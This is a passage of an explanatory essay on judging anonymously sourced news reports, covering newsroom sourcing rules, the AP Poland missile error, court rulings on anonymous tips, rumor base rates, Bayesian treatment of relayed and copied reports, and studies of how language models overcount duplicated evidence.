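Newsrooms also differ in what they tell readers about a source. The Associated Press requires a story to explain why the source asked for anonymity and to describe the source well enough to establish credibility. "Two people familiar with the matter" with no further explanation would meet neither requirement. The Washington Post rejects "sources" and "informed sources" but gives "sources familiar with the thinking of defense lawyers in the case" as an acceptable example. That phrase at least identifies what the sources are familiar with, though someone can be familiar with a lawyer's thinking at second or third hand.

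The Washington Post's *Washington Post note on use of confidential sources* (2004), the memo that covers motives, has good advice for disputes in particular. In a story about a fight between the Pentagon and the State Department, it calls the description "an administration official" useless, because officials on both sides fit it. The newsletter's description has the same defect. Friends of the chief scientist and allies of the chief executive could both be "familiar with the matter". (A motive affects which facts a source chooses to pass on, as well as whether they are true.)

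An assistant is usually repeating what another organization learned from an unnamed source, and newsrooms have rules for that as well. Before AP picks up such a story, its journalists must make a genuine effort to get the information on the record or at least confirm it themselves. If they can't do either but AP still uses the material, it must credit the original outlet and pass on that outlet's description of the source. RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources*, guidance for broadcast journalists, gives similar advice on crediting the outlet and describing the source. An assistant can do both, but it can't phone Norvane's engineers to confirm the claim, so it should be less confident in it.

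### How often newsrooms break their own rules

A written rule is only weak evidence that anyone followed it. Andrew Alexander, The Washington Post's ombudsman until 2011, examined the paper's use of unnamed sources more than once. Adweek's *A Few WaPo News Notes* quotes him as finding some of its standards "routinely ignored". iMediaEthics' *WaPo Bloggers Not Following Anonymous Sources Guidelines* reports that he also found the paper's staff-written news blogs "replete with violations". It notes that the rules call for explaining why a source received confidentiality.

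The press critic Jay Rosen pointed out in *Romenesko Letters* that ombudsmen at both the Post and The New York Times had reported repeated violations of written policy, which raises the question of whether that policy is the real one. He suggested that newsrooms might override the rules when they want to beat a rival to a story. If so, newsrooms are least likely to follow the rules on exclusive breaking news, which is when an assistant most needs to rely on them.

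The Times tightened its policy in March 2016, after its public editor, Margaret Sullivan, criticized its use of unnamed sources for years. Poynter (2016) reports that the new policy required an editor to know a source's identity before publication and made direct quotations from anonymous sources harder to approve. NPR (2025) says that only specific senior editors can approve an anonymous source, after questioning the reporters and producers involved.

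Most of this evidence of breaches is more than a decade old and comes from two newspapers. Ombudsmen also hear mainly about stories that readers dislike, so their complaints can't show what share of stories broke a rule. But the complaints are reason enough for an assistant not to assume that a source met the published standard just because the outlet has one. To judge whether stories that break the rules are also wrong more often, an assistant would need the record of how such reports turn out.

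### The missile that was not Russia's

On 15 November 2022 an explosion killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the border with Ukraine. The same day, AP sent an alert that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, attributing the claim to a "senior U.S. intelligence official". Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to defend each other, so the alert raised the possibility of a wider war. The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland* recounts how Reuters and others repeated the claim and social media users began speculating about NATO's response.

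The next day AP took the story down and replaced it with a correction. The missiles were Russian-made, but Ukraine had most likely fired them to defend itself against a Russian attack.

AP's rules on direct knowledge and a manager's approval were already in force. *The Danger of Taking Official Claims at Face Value* (2022), which draws on a Washington Post investigation, reports that the reporter James LaPorta passed on the official's tip at about 1:30 p.m., and an editor immediately asked whether to send an alert. AP sent it less than half an hour later. Its journalists briefly discussed in internal messages whether they needed a second source. Outside the Beltway's *AP Fires Reporter For Reporting* quotes one message saying, in effect, that nobody could imagine a US intelligence official being "wrong on this".

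LaPorta also told colleagues that a senior manager had vetted the source. The manager had approved the same source for earlier stories but, according to people at AP, didn't know that LaPorta was using the source for this one. Bauder (2022), in *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error*, adds that the first version of the story gave no reason for the official's anonymity, although AP requires one. AP fired LaPorta and reviewed its procedures. (Bauder, writing for AP, attributed the firing to unnamed people and did explain their reason: they were discussing personnel matters.)

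AP allows a story to rest on a single source only when that source is an authoritative figure who gives a very detailed account. This alert cited a senior official but gave almost no detail. A senior official could obtain good information but might not have it within hours of an explosion. Radar operators or investigators at the site might have known directly who fired the missile, but readers couldn't tell whether the official had spoken to any of them.

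The source's record couldn't settle the matter either. A manager had trusted the official on earlier stories, perhaps rightly, but a reliable person can still be wrong about a new event. Naming the official would not have guaranteed accuracy. Bauder notes that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, also wrongly blamed Russia in public that day.

An assistant that had split the alert into separate claims would have done fairly well. The explosion, its location and the two deaths were all real. Only the claim about who fired the missile was wrong, and it was also the hardest to verify so soon. Confirmation of the deaths was not evidence for that claim, since two people would have been dead whichever army had fired.

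### What courts have learned about anonymous tips

American judges have had to decide how much weight an anonymous accusation deserves when parts of it check out. Police who receive a tip can often confirm its innocent details, such as what a suspect is wearing, before deciding whether to stop or search the person. In three Supreme Court decisions, the answer depended heavily on which details the police had confirmed.

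In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), an anonymous letter had told police that a married couple was dealing drugs, and that the wife would drive their car to Florida and the husband would fly down a few days later and drive it back with drugs in the trunk. Police confirmed that the husband flew to Florida, stayed in a room registered to his wife, and set off north by car the next morning. The Court held that this was enough for a search warrant. None of those acts is a crime, but the letter had predicted them, and a person who knew the couple's travel plans might well know about their drug dealing too. Justice Stevens pointed out in dissent that the letter had said the wife would fly home, but she was in the car with her husband.

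The tip in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000) was much thinner. An anonymous caller said that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched a man who fitted the description and found a gun. The Court ruled unanimously that the search was unlawful. Anyone walking past could have described the shirt, so the description helped police find the right person but didn't show that the caller knew about a gun. The Court wrote that a tip has to be reliable "in its assertion of illegality". Finding the gun didn't strengthen the evidence police had before the search.

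*Navarette v. California* (2014) divided the Court five to four. A 911 caller reported that a pickup truck had just run her off the road, and gave its make and license plate. Police found and stopped the truck. The majority thought the tip reliable enough because the caller was describing something that had just happened to her, and because callers know that the authorities can trace 911 calls and prosecute false reports. Goldberg thinks most anonymous speech lacks this kind of pressure. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the truck's location and license plate showed only that the caller had seen it, and that officers had followed it for about five minutes without seeing any bad driving.

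These rulings decide when police may act, which requires less than proof, and a stop requires less evidence than a search warrant. But their reasoning about details also applies to news. Suppose the newsletter correctly reports that Norvane's chief scientist left on a Tuesday and that the company had scheduled the test for March. A source who knew that Norvane skipped the test would get both dates right perhaps 95% of the time. An employee who made up the accusation would get them right perhaps 90% of the time, because everyone in the building knows them. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so the correct dates should barely change anyone's credence in claim B.

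A detail is stronger evidence when a false accuser would probably get it wrong. If the newsletter had been first to report that Norvane would postpone its product launch to run the missing test, and the company then did so, that would be strong evidence. The prediction would be hard to make without inside knowledge, and it would bear on the accusation itself.

### What raises or lowers the weight

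No study has measured all of these factors against each other, so their order is a judgment. The most important come first.

1. **Whether the source observed the disputed event.** An engineer who watched Norvane cancel the test is worth far more than a colleague who heard about it. If the report doesn't specify, the assistant should allow for the source being secondhand.
2. **Whether anything else supports the accusation itself.** An authentic test log or a second, independent observer would add a great deal. So would a successful prediction that only an insider could have made.
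3. **Whether anyone accountable knows who the source is.** A newsroom that has checked the name and answers for the story restores some of the missing pressure. An anonymous post with nobody behind it should move a credence very little.
4. **How the outlet has handled such stories before.** Scoops that later proved true, and prompt corrections of those that didn't, raise the weight. Haste lowers it, especially when a single source supplied the story within the last hour.
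5. **What the source stands to gain or lose.** Someone who risks a job to speak, with nothing obvious to gain, deserves more credit than someone who benefits if the accusation sticks. If the story is silent about motive, the assistant should consider both.
6. **Why the source is hiding.** A specific and believable fear removes a ground for suspicion but doesn't support the claim. Convenience is a poor reason.
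7. **The source's rank.** A senior title helps only if people in that position would know this particular fact by now.
8. **Correct but harmless details, and the number of times others have repeated the story.** Neither should count for much. Dates that everyone at Norvane knows can't show that the company skipped a test, however many pages print them.

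## How often anonymously sourced reports turn out true

Each of these factors raises or lowers a credence from a starting point, which should usually be a base rate, the share of similar past claims that turned out true. Without one, a reader must judge mostly by how plausible the story sounds. In September 1993 the Seattle Times ran a front-page article on whether General Electric might buy Boeing, calling the idea "not entirely far-fetched". The story was plausible because GE's ambitious chairman seemed to be preparing for a big acquisition, but GE never made a bid. Ahern and Sosyura recount the episode in their study of merger rumors.

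### Choosing what to compare with

A base rate depends on which past claims count as similar. When bird flu broke out in Vietnam in early 2004, the World Health Organization's Western Pacific office assigned an officer to follow up rumors of further outbreaks. Samaan, Patel and colleagues (2005), in *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1*, report that 9 of the 40 rumors were true, or 23%. But only 1 of about 24 rumors about sick people was true, compared with 8 of roughly 16 about sick animals. The overall rate of 23% was therefore more than five times too high for rumors about people and less than half the right figure for rumors about animals.

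A narrower comparison class fits the new claim better but contains fewer cases, so its rate is less reliable. If one rumor in 24 turned out true, the count could easily have been none or three. As a rule of thumb, an assistant should use the narrowest class that still has a few dozen cases, matching the type of claim first and the type of source second. It should choose the class before looking up the rates, because published rates for rumors run from 4% to 95%, and an assistant that chose afterwards could justify almost any answer.

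### The record for merger rumors

Of the 501 merger rumors from 2000 to 2011 that Ahern and Sosyura studied, 167 (33%) led to a public bid within a year. These rumors are comparable to a story like Norvane's because 92% of the articles named no specific source. Only 16% of the rumors led to a bid within a month, 15% named the right bidder, and 8% did both. A claim that someone will bid for a company is therefore much more likely to be true than a claim that a particular firm will bid for it soon, even when both come from the same article.

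The rates varied widely between outlets and between reporters:

| Outlet or reporter | Rumors first reported | Followed by a bid |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | 10 | 80% |
| Financial Times | 8 | 63% |
| Wall Street Journal | 158 | 39% |
| Dow Jones News Service | 67 | 39% |
| New York Times | 38 | 29% |
| Reuters | 26 | 19% |
| Los Angeles Times | 6 | 17% |
| Dennis Berman, Wall Street Journal | 24 | 63% |
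| Andrew Ross Sorkin, New York Times | 19 | 42% |
| Robert Frank, Wall Street Journal | 13 | 23% |

Many of these differences could be due to luck. Bloomberg's 80% comes from eight true rumors out of ten, and an outlet that was right half the time would do at least that well in about 5% of such samples. One simple correction is to add ten imaginary rumors to each record, a third of them true. Bloomberg's rate then drops to 57% and the Los Angeles Times' rises to 27%, while the Wall Street Journal's barely changes. The choice of ten is a judgment call, but an assistant needs some correction like this whenever it has found only a handful of an outlet's past scoops.

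The reporter mattered more than the newspaper. A paper's age, circulation and type of ownership didn't predict whether its rumors came true, while Berman and Frank had very different records at the same paper. Records like these also go out of date. By the time *Rumors, accuracy and the M&A beat* (Roush, 2014) discussed the study, Berman had become an editor and no longer actively covered mergers.

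### What separated true rumors from false ones

Ahern and Sosyura also estimated how features of the article, the reporter and the company affected the odds that a rumor would come true. Their coefficients imply these multipliers:

| Feature | Effect on the odds of a bid |
|---|---|
| The article describes the companies as in talks, not just the subject of speculation | × 3.7 |
| It describes the talks as preliminary | × 2.1 |
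| It gives a takeover price | × 1.9 |
| Each additional possible bidder it mentions | × 1.1 |
| A reporter on the story studied journalism | × 3.2 |
| A reporter on the story specializes in the company's industry | × 1.8 |
| The company owns one of the world's most valuable brands | × 0.6 |
| Each additional weak word ("maybe", "appears", "suggests") per 200 words | × 0.7 |

Older reporters were also more accurate. The evidence is weaker for industry expertise and famous brands than for the other factors. The estimates come from three separate models, so an assistant shouldn't multiply all the estimates in the column together.

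Specific details, such as a price, probably mean that the source knows something about the negotiations. Hedging words probably mean that the reporter has doubts. An assistant should keep those words when it summarizes a story, because removing them makes a doubtful report look solid.

Ahern and Sosyura attribute the result for famous companies to newspapers' incentive to sell copies. Editors may print a rumor about a household name even when the evidence is thin, because it attracts readers. Users probably ask assistants mostly about well-known companies, and if the same pattern holds for other disputes, stories about those companies deserve extra doubt.

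Whether an article named its source made no detectable difference. This is compatible with Goldberg's argument that anonymity weakens testimony, because only about 40 articles named anyone, and many of the named sources were analysts or fund managers. They may have been guessing, so they weren't obviously more reliable than unnamed people who knew the facts.

### How much investors believed

Share prices roughly measure how much readers trusted these stories. On the day of publication, the rumored target's shares rose an average of 4.3% relative to the market. The rise was 6.9% for rumors that came true and 3.0% for those that didn't, so investors could partly tell the two apart.

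Over the next ten trading days, the average target lost 1.4%. If investors had judged the rumors correctly, later gains on the true ones would have balanced later losses on the false ones. The loss suggests that they believed the average rumor too much. This isn't strong evidence, because a loss that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and after twenty days the average loss had shrunk to 0.8%.

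Better evidence comes from what investors overlooked. Ahern and Sosyura found that weak words and famous brands still predicted false rumors after controlling for the first day's price change, so investors hadn't fully allowed for either. Investors also pushed the price up about two percentage points more when the source was unnamed, although the study found no evidence that such rumors were more likely to be true.

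### What the merger figures leave out

A rumor counts as false in this record even if the companies were negotiating and then gave up. Ahern and Sosyura checked whether this could explain their result for famous companies by looking at withdrawn public bids. Bidders were no more likely to withdraw bids for famous companies, so that result probably stands. But the 33% understates how often the sources were telling the truth about the talks.

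Publishing a true report about a planned deal can make the report look false, because the leak can cause the deal to fall through. In *M&A Rumors about Unlisted Firms*, Alperovych, Cumming and colleagues (2021) studied 68,044 completed or abandoned deals for companies that weren't on a stock exchange. They estimate that a leak before the official announcement cut the chance of completing a deal by about 26%. In the raw data, 35% of leaked deals were completed, compared with 76% of the others, but this gap exaggerates the effect because the study counts as leaked every deal that never reached an announcement.

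This matters less for claims about the past. A report that Norvane's board plans to fire the chief executive might make the board back down, but no report can change whether the company skipped a test last March. The merger record therefore probably understates how likely claim B is to be true.

Merger reports are also unusually easy to check because a bid is a public event with a date, whereas nobody announces the real reason for an ouster that way. A study of reported motives would have to leave out most cases or rely on someone's opinion of the motive, so an assistant has no good base rate for claim D, that Norvane's chief scientist lost her job because of the test.

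### Football transfers and breaking news

Football transfer rumors can also be checked against actual transfers, and two such checks gave different results. In *January transfer window*, the BBC checked almost 800 rumors from its daily gossip column in the summer of 2016 and found that just over one in three became a transfer. Two researchers in Mainz compared 2,132 articles about Bundesliga transfers from 2010 to 2013 with the moves that followed. About two-thirds of the articles were correct, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Every Third Media Coverage of Transfers in the German Bundesliga Is Wrong*.

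The German researchers covered two sports magazines and three national newspapers, while the BBC's column drew on 41 outlets, so better sourcing may explain part of the gap. Counting articles instead of rumors can also raise the rate. Suppose one true transfer gets six articles and three false rumors get one each. Two-thirds of the articles are correct, but only a quarter of the rumors are.

Rumors during breaking news appear to turn out true more often. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, examined 330 Twitter conversations, most of them about five events such as the Charlie Hebdo shooting in Paris. Journalists who had followed the events judged 159 of the rumors true and 68 false, and could not settle the other 103. So 70% of the settled rumors were true, but only 48% of all the rumors were confirmed. The researchers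 had picked widely shared tweets, and several conversations often concerned the same story, so the rate for distinct or obscure rumors could be quite different.

True rumors were also settled much faster, in a median of about 2 hours, compared with more than 14 for false ones. The bird flu investigators saw the same pattern, with true rumors taking 2.7 days on average and false ones 9.3. Confirming that something happened is often easier than establishing that it didn't.

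A count made early therefore makes rumors look more reliable than they are. Suppose half of 100 rumors are true, and by evening journalists have confirmed 40 of the true ones and debunked 10 of the false ones. Then 80% of the settled rumors are true, but only 10 of the 50 open ones, or 20%, are. An assistant asked about an open rumor that evening should start from 20%. This reasoning works only when a true claim would normally be confirmed quickly. Witnesses can confirm a shooting within hours, but a skipped test might stay secret for months, so a day without confirmation should hardly lower the credence in claim B.

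### Why office rumors seem so accurate

The highest figures are for workplace rumors. Rochester Institute of Technology's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them*, which describes a book by the psychologists Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia, reports that most are "95 percent accurate". The American Management Association's *I Heard It Through the Grapevine* gives 80% and says this seems "incredibly high".

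There are good reasons to expect office rumors to be fairly accurate. Bordia and DiFonzo, in *Rumors during organizational change*, point out that employees badly want the facts when their jobs are at stake, and are good at finding them when they can check. They also need colleagues to keep trusting them, so they avoid passing on rumors they don't believe. Theodore Caplow's 1947 study of American soldiers in the Second World War found that many reports became more accurate as they spread, because they kept circulating among men who could correct them.

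But the 95% figure comes from research in which employees and public relations professionals recalled rumors from their own experience. DiFonzo and Bordia (2002), in *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy*, similarly surveyed senior communications executives about episodes they had been through. People probably remember a rumor of layoffs better if the layoffs happened. Sandman (2008), in *Rumors*, describes a similar bias after accidents, when investigators discover that officials had ignored earlier warnings. Nobody counts the ignored rumors that came to nothing. The merger and bird flu studies avoided most of this bias because they collected rumors regardless of outcome.

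Disputes also give people motives that make office rumors less accurate. Bordia and DiFonzo expect rumors to be less accurate when people spread them to protect their self-image or please their own group. They report that employees who feel their employer has broken its promises are much more likely to spread damaging rumors about management, partly out of revenge. A rumor among Norvane's engineers about which laboratory will close next month might deserve a probability near the high workplace figures, but a rumor in the same building that the chief executive ignored safety deserves a lower one, particularly if the staff have already taken sides.

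None of these records covers accusations like claim B. The merger rumors have similar sourcing but are mostly predictions, and the office rumors have a similar setting but come from a sample that makes such rumors look more accurate than they are. A starting credence between about 35% and 65% seems reasonable, though that range is a judgment. The outcomes of twenty or so of the newsletter's earlier scoops about companies would be a better guide, if the assistant can find them.

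### Counting publication twice

The likelihood ratio of a published report applies to the odds before publication. Every rumor in the merger study had been published, so the study's 33% rate, or odds of 1 to 2, already takes publication into account. Suppose newspapers are six times as likely to print a true rumor as a false one. An assistant that multiplies the study's odds by 6 counts publication twice and gets 3 to 1, or 75%, for a type of report that comes true a third of the time. With a ratio of 6, the odds before publication would have been 1 to 12, or about 8%.

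Multiplying was correct in the first Norvane calculation because the 25% was the share of all sudden departures in which the company pushed the person out, whether or not anyone reported it. If 25% had been the share of the newsletter's ouster stories that proved true, the credence after reading the story would have been 25% without any multiplying.

The same applies to any feature typical of the reports in the sample. Since 92% of the merger articles named no source, the 33% already accounts for nearly all of the doubt that an unnamed source warrants, so an assistant shouldn't lower it again for that reason.

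When only some of the reports behind a base rate have a feature, the assistant should adjust the base rate by less than the feature's full multiplier. About 39% of the merger articles gave a price, and their rumors had roughly twice the odds of coming true as rumors in articles that didn't. If nothing else differed between them, rumors with a price came true about 43% of the time and those without about 28%. Doubling the average odds would give 50%, which is too high because the average already includes the articles with a price. But an authentic test log that surfaces the next day is new evidence that the base rate doesn't include, so the assistant can multiply the odds by its full likelihood ratio.

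## Combining secondhand and repeated reports

A base rate for the typical published report doesn't show how much weaker a secondhand account is as evidence than a firsthand one, or how much a second outlet's report adds. To work that out, an assistant has to start from its credence before anyone reported anything. Suppose its credence at that point in claim B, that Norvane skipped the safety test, is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. This is lower than the 35–65% suggested for accusations already in print because that range already takes publication into account.

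### What a relay does to a report

Suppose the engineer responsible for the test has a 60% chance of accusing Norvane of skipping it if Norvane did, and a 10% chance if Norvane ran it. Her accusation has a likelihood ratio of 6, so hearing it directly would raise the credence from 20% to 60%.

But the newsletter's source may be a colleague who says she told him. He is a relay, because he passes on her report without adding an observation of his own. If she did say it, he has a 90% chance of telling the newsletter. If she didn't, there is still a 20% chance that he tells the newsletter she did, perhaps because he misheard her or took a guess for a fact. The newsletter can therefore get the story in two ways, and the assistant has to add them up:

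- If Norvane skipped the test: (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.62
- If Norvane ran the test: (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.27

The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 0.62/0.27, or about 2.3, and the credence rises only to about 36%. Most of the drop in the ratio comes from the second line, where 0.18 of the 0.27 is from cases in which the engineer never made the accusation and her colleague reported it anyway.

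A better witness wouldn't raise the credence much. If the engineer always spoke up when the test was skipped and never otherwise, the ratio would be 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and the credence 53%. No witness can push it higher, because the colleague's reliability sets the limit. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) derive a similar limit in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. They show that a reporter who tells the truth 80% of the time can't supply a ratio above 0.8/0.2, or 4, however clear the thing reported was.

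Each further relay weakens the report. If the colleague told an equally reliable friend, and the friend told the newsletter, the ratio would be 1.6 and the credence 29%. With a third relay, the credence would be 25%, only five points above the 20% it started from. Sources described as "two people familiar with the matter" could be at any point in such a chain.

Lawyers and psychologists call this reasoning cascaded inference, because each conclusion becomes the evidence for the next. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), Schum and Martin worked out likelihood ratios for many forms of trial evidence. They blamed much of the earlier confusion on a failure to distinguish an event from testimony about it. In the Norvane case, the skipped test, the engineer's statement that Norvane skipped it, and the colleague's statement that she said so need to be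 kept apart.

Schum and Martin also found that a chain can't be stronger than its weakest link, wherever that link is. This holds only if each step depends on nothing but the step before it. If the colleague had seen the empty test log himself, he would be more likely to repeat her story when it was true, and his report would add some evidence of its own. An assistant should look for any sign that a secondhand source also saw some of the evidence firsthand.

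The order of the links can matter slightly. Phillips and Hahn, in *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, compare what Bayes' rule implies with what people think when two witnesses of different reliability swap places in a chain. Suppose the engineer's story passes through the colleague and then through a more careful friend, who has only a 5% chance of passing on something he never heard. The credence is 34% in that order and 33% if the careful friend comes first, because then nobody can filter out the colleague's inventions. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the numbers.

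### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody has measured these probabilities for Norvane's staff, so the 36% is only as good as the guesses behind it. Changing one guess at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | Likelihood ratio | Credence in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 36% |
| The relay has a 5% chance of passing on something the witness didn't say, not 20% | 4.1 | 51% |
| The relay has a 50% chance of doing so | 1.4 | 26% |
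| The relay passes on only half of what the witness did say | 1.7 | 29% |
| The witness seldom speaks: 6% if B is true, 1% if it is false | 1.2 | 23% |
| The credence before any report is 40%, not 20% | 2.3 | 60% |

Only the ratio of the relay's two probabilities matters, as with the newsletter in the first Norvane calculation. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, uses the term "lie factor" for the chance of a false account divided by the chance of a correct one.

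When a witness's claim reaches us through someone else, how often the witness speaks matters as well as the ratio. If an engineer almost never speaks, her colleague has many more occasions to report something she didn't say, and those false reports far outnumber the few true ones. A secondhand story about something that insiders rarely disclose therefore deserves particular caution, unless the person relaying it is very reliable.

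With these inputs the credence ranges from 23% to 60%, so an assistant shouldn't quote "36%" to a user as if it were a measurement. It can say that a secondhand accusation makes the claim more likely but leaves it well short of established, which is true for most of the table.

### Why courts restrict hearsay

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. If the colleague testified that the engineer told him about the test, the other side's lawyer could question him, but nobody could ask her how she knew, whether she was guessing, or whether she had fallen out with her boss. She wouldn't have been under oath, and the jury couldn't watch her answer. Courts also worry that jurors give hearsay too much weight. In criminal cases, a defendant also has a right to confront the prosecution's witnesses.

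The rule has many exceptions, usually for statements whose circumstances make them more trustworthy or whose exclusion would do too much harm. In *Davis v. Washington* (2006), the Supreme Court let a jury hear a recorded emergency call in which a woman named her attacker, although she didn't testify. The Court distinguished her call from giving evidence for a trial because she was describing an emergency as it happened in order to get help.

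An assistant can't adopt the general rule against hearsay, because it would have almost no evidence to use in the first days of a dispute. It also has no jury to protect. Schum and Martin observe that lawyers have written a great deal about when to admit hearsay and very little about how much it is worth. The reasons behind the rule still apply, though, and a newsletter's reader is worse off than a juror because the reader can't see anyone question the colleague either.

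### Three outlets and one source

By two o'clock a business site and an aggregator have repeated the newsletter's item. Once the newsletter had published, both would have copied it whether or not the accusation was true, so each repeat has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the assistant's credence should stay at 36%. If the assistant treated the three pages as independent, it would multiply the odds by 2.3 three times, for a combined ratio of about 12, and reach a credence of 75%.

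Copies are common enough for this mistake to matter. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017–2019 for near-duplicates and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. The true share was probably higher, because many of the matching articles weren't in the sample. In a labelled sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 carried the same news-agency story and 40 came from papers with the same owner. Another 27 shared only standard text, such as login pages, and weren't copies.

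Reports can also be partly dependent on each other. Suppose three outlets each found a different colleague, and all three colleagues heard the story from the same engineer. If the colleagues pass it on independently, the chance of all three reports is 0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.2³ = 0.441 if B is true, and 0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.080 if B is false.

| Where the three reports come from | Likelihood ratio | Credence in B |
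|---|---|---|
| Three engineers, each through a different colleague | 12.1 | 75% |
| One engineer, through three colleagues | 5.5 | 58% |
| One engineer, through one colleague, with two outlets copying the third | 2.3 | 36% |

Reports from three colleagues make it nearly certain that the engineer made the claim. They don't make her more likely to be right, so even a hundred such reports would leave the credence at 60%, the same as hearing the claim from her directly. More reports of what the same witness said are useful mainly when it is unclear whether the witness said it.

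Often the assistant doesn't know whether two reports share a source. The former engineer quoted in the newspaper may also be the source of the newsletter's story. Suppose she was responsible for the test and the newspaper quoted her accurately. If she was also the newsletter's original witness, its secondhand version adds nothing to what she told the newspaper, and the credence is 60%. If the witness was a different engineer, the two reports together raise it to 77%. If both cases start out equally likely, the credence is 66%. This is slightly below the midpoint because two reports are more likely to agree when they come from the same person, so their agreement is slight evidence that they do.

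Even separate witnesses can make the same mistake. Two engineers who never spoke to each other might both have looked at a test calendar that nobody had updated. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what such reports are worth in an artificial problem with a yes-or-no answer. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the researchers varied the correlation between the errors of reports from one source. Applying their results to the Norvane ratio of 2.3 gives a rough idea of the effect:

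| Correlation between the reports' errors | Three agreeing reports are worth | Approximate credence in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent reports | 75% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 51% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 36% |

At a modest correlation of 0.3, the second and third reports together add only as much as 0.7 of an independent report. Shao and colleagues also give an older formula for measurements with normally distributed errors, in which k reports with correlation ρ count as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. This never exceeds 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.3 a thousand reports would count as only about 3.3. Nobody knows the correlation in a real dispute, but the table is still a reason to add less for each new report when the sources work in the same team, read the same messages, or take the same side.

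Extra witnesses to one event may also add little support to a claim that depends on it. Schum (2013), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, gives an example from the Sacco and Vanzetti murder trial, where one witness's testimony had value to the extent that an earlier witness, Pelser, wasn't credible. The same applies to claim D, that the skipped test was the reason Norvane forced out its chief scientist. Suppose that if Norvane skipped the test, there is a 30% chance that this was the reason. One firsthand witness to the skipped test puts D at 18%, a second independent one at 27%, and a third at 29%. However many engineers saw the empty test log, their testimony can't raise D above 30%, because none of them knows why the board acted.

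### How people and models count copies

Schum and Martin tested how well people handle such evidence by having them weigh the same trial testimony in several equivalent ways. When people had to combine a large amount of testimony in their heads, they counted redundant testimony twice and sometimes treated witnesses who contradicted each other as if they agreed. These errors disappeared when people assessed the same evidence one logical step at a time. This is a good reason to fill in the table of observers, relays and publishers before forming an overall view.

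Some language models make the same mistake. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by either one news report or three identical copies from different outlets. With three copies instead of one report, the share of false claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, a rise that could be due to chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. Aggregators usually reword what they copy, so even Gemini 2.5 Pro could have mistaken the Norvane copies for confirmation.

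These are older models, and a wider comparison suggests that newer ones vary greatly. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagree about something mundane, such as which cabinet a binder is in. In one test, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They asked the models which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which answer the evidence supported. Then they swapped the records and asked again.

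Almost all the stronger models could identify the better source. What they did with that knowledge differed completely:

| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices when the records were swapped | Change when reports had separate origins | Same change, with exactly two relays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 | 42 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 | 27 |
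| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 9 | 59 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-6 Sol's answer always matched the source with the better record, while Qwen3.8-27B's answer never changed. GPT-5.4's answer barely depended on the records but depended strongly on whether the reports came from one original observation or two. Two assistants could therefore read the same Norvane stories, agree about where each one came from, and still reach opposite conclusions.

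Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these questions, so the figures measure influence rather than accuracy. But when two sources differ only in that one has been right seven times in eight and the other half the time, the first is more likely to be right, and a model that never switches fails to use relevant evidence. A switch needn't mean that the model relies heavily on track records, since a small change in credence can change a forced choice.

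The last two columns also show that how much independence affects a model's choices depends on the setup. It hardly affected GPT-6 Sol's choices in a design that also varied track records and evidence quality, but it moved them by 42 points in a simpler comparison where two relays passed on either one original record or two. Repeating a single report moved Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 17 points in one direction and GPT-6 Sol's by 23 points in the other, though repetition adds no evidence.

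A user might try to check an answer by asking several chatbots, but *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of agreeing messages does not directly measure how strong the evidence is. Systems that share a model family or a search index may add much less evidence than their number suggests. Three chatbots that all found the newsletter item are in the same position as the business site and the aggregator.

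### Impossible numbers that look rigorous

Models can also misjudge the individual reports they combine. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source sometimes backed its estimate with a statistic that couldn't be right. In one case it surveyed 2,400 customers and reported a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, which would have required a sample in the millions.

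The models identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time when they reviewed this claim alone, but largely believed it when it appeared among the other sources. Across three subjects, a lone dissenter gained about 74% as much influence from adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of the method as from adding valid ones. When asked which source was most credible, the models picked the one with impossible numbers in 76–100% of cases, compared with 7–36% when it made the same claim without supporting detail.

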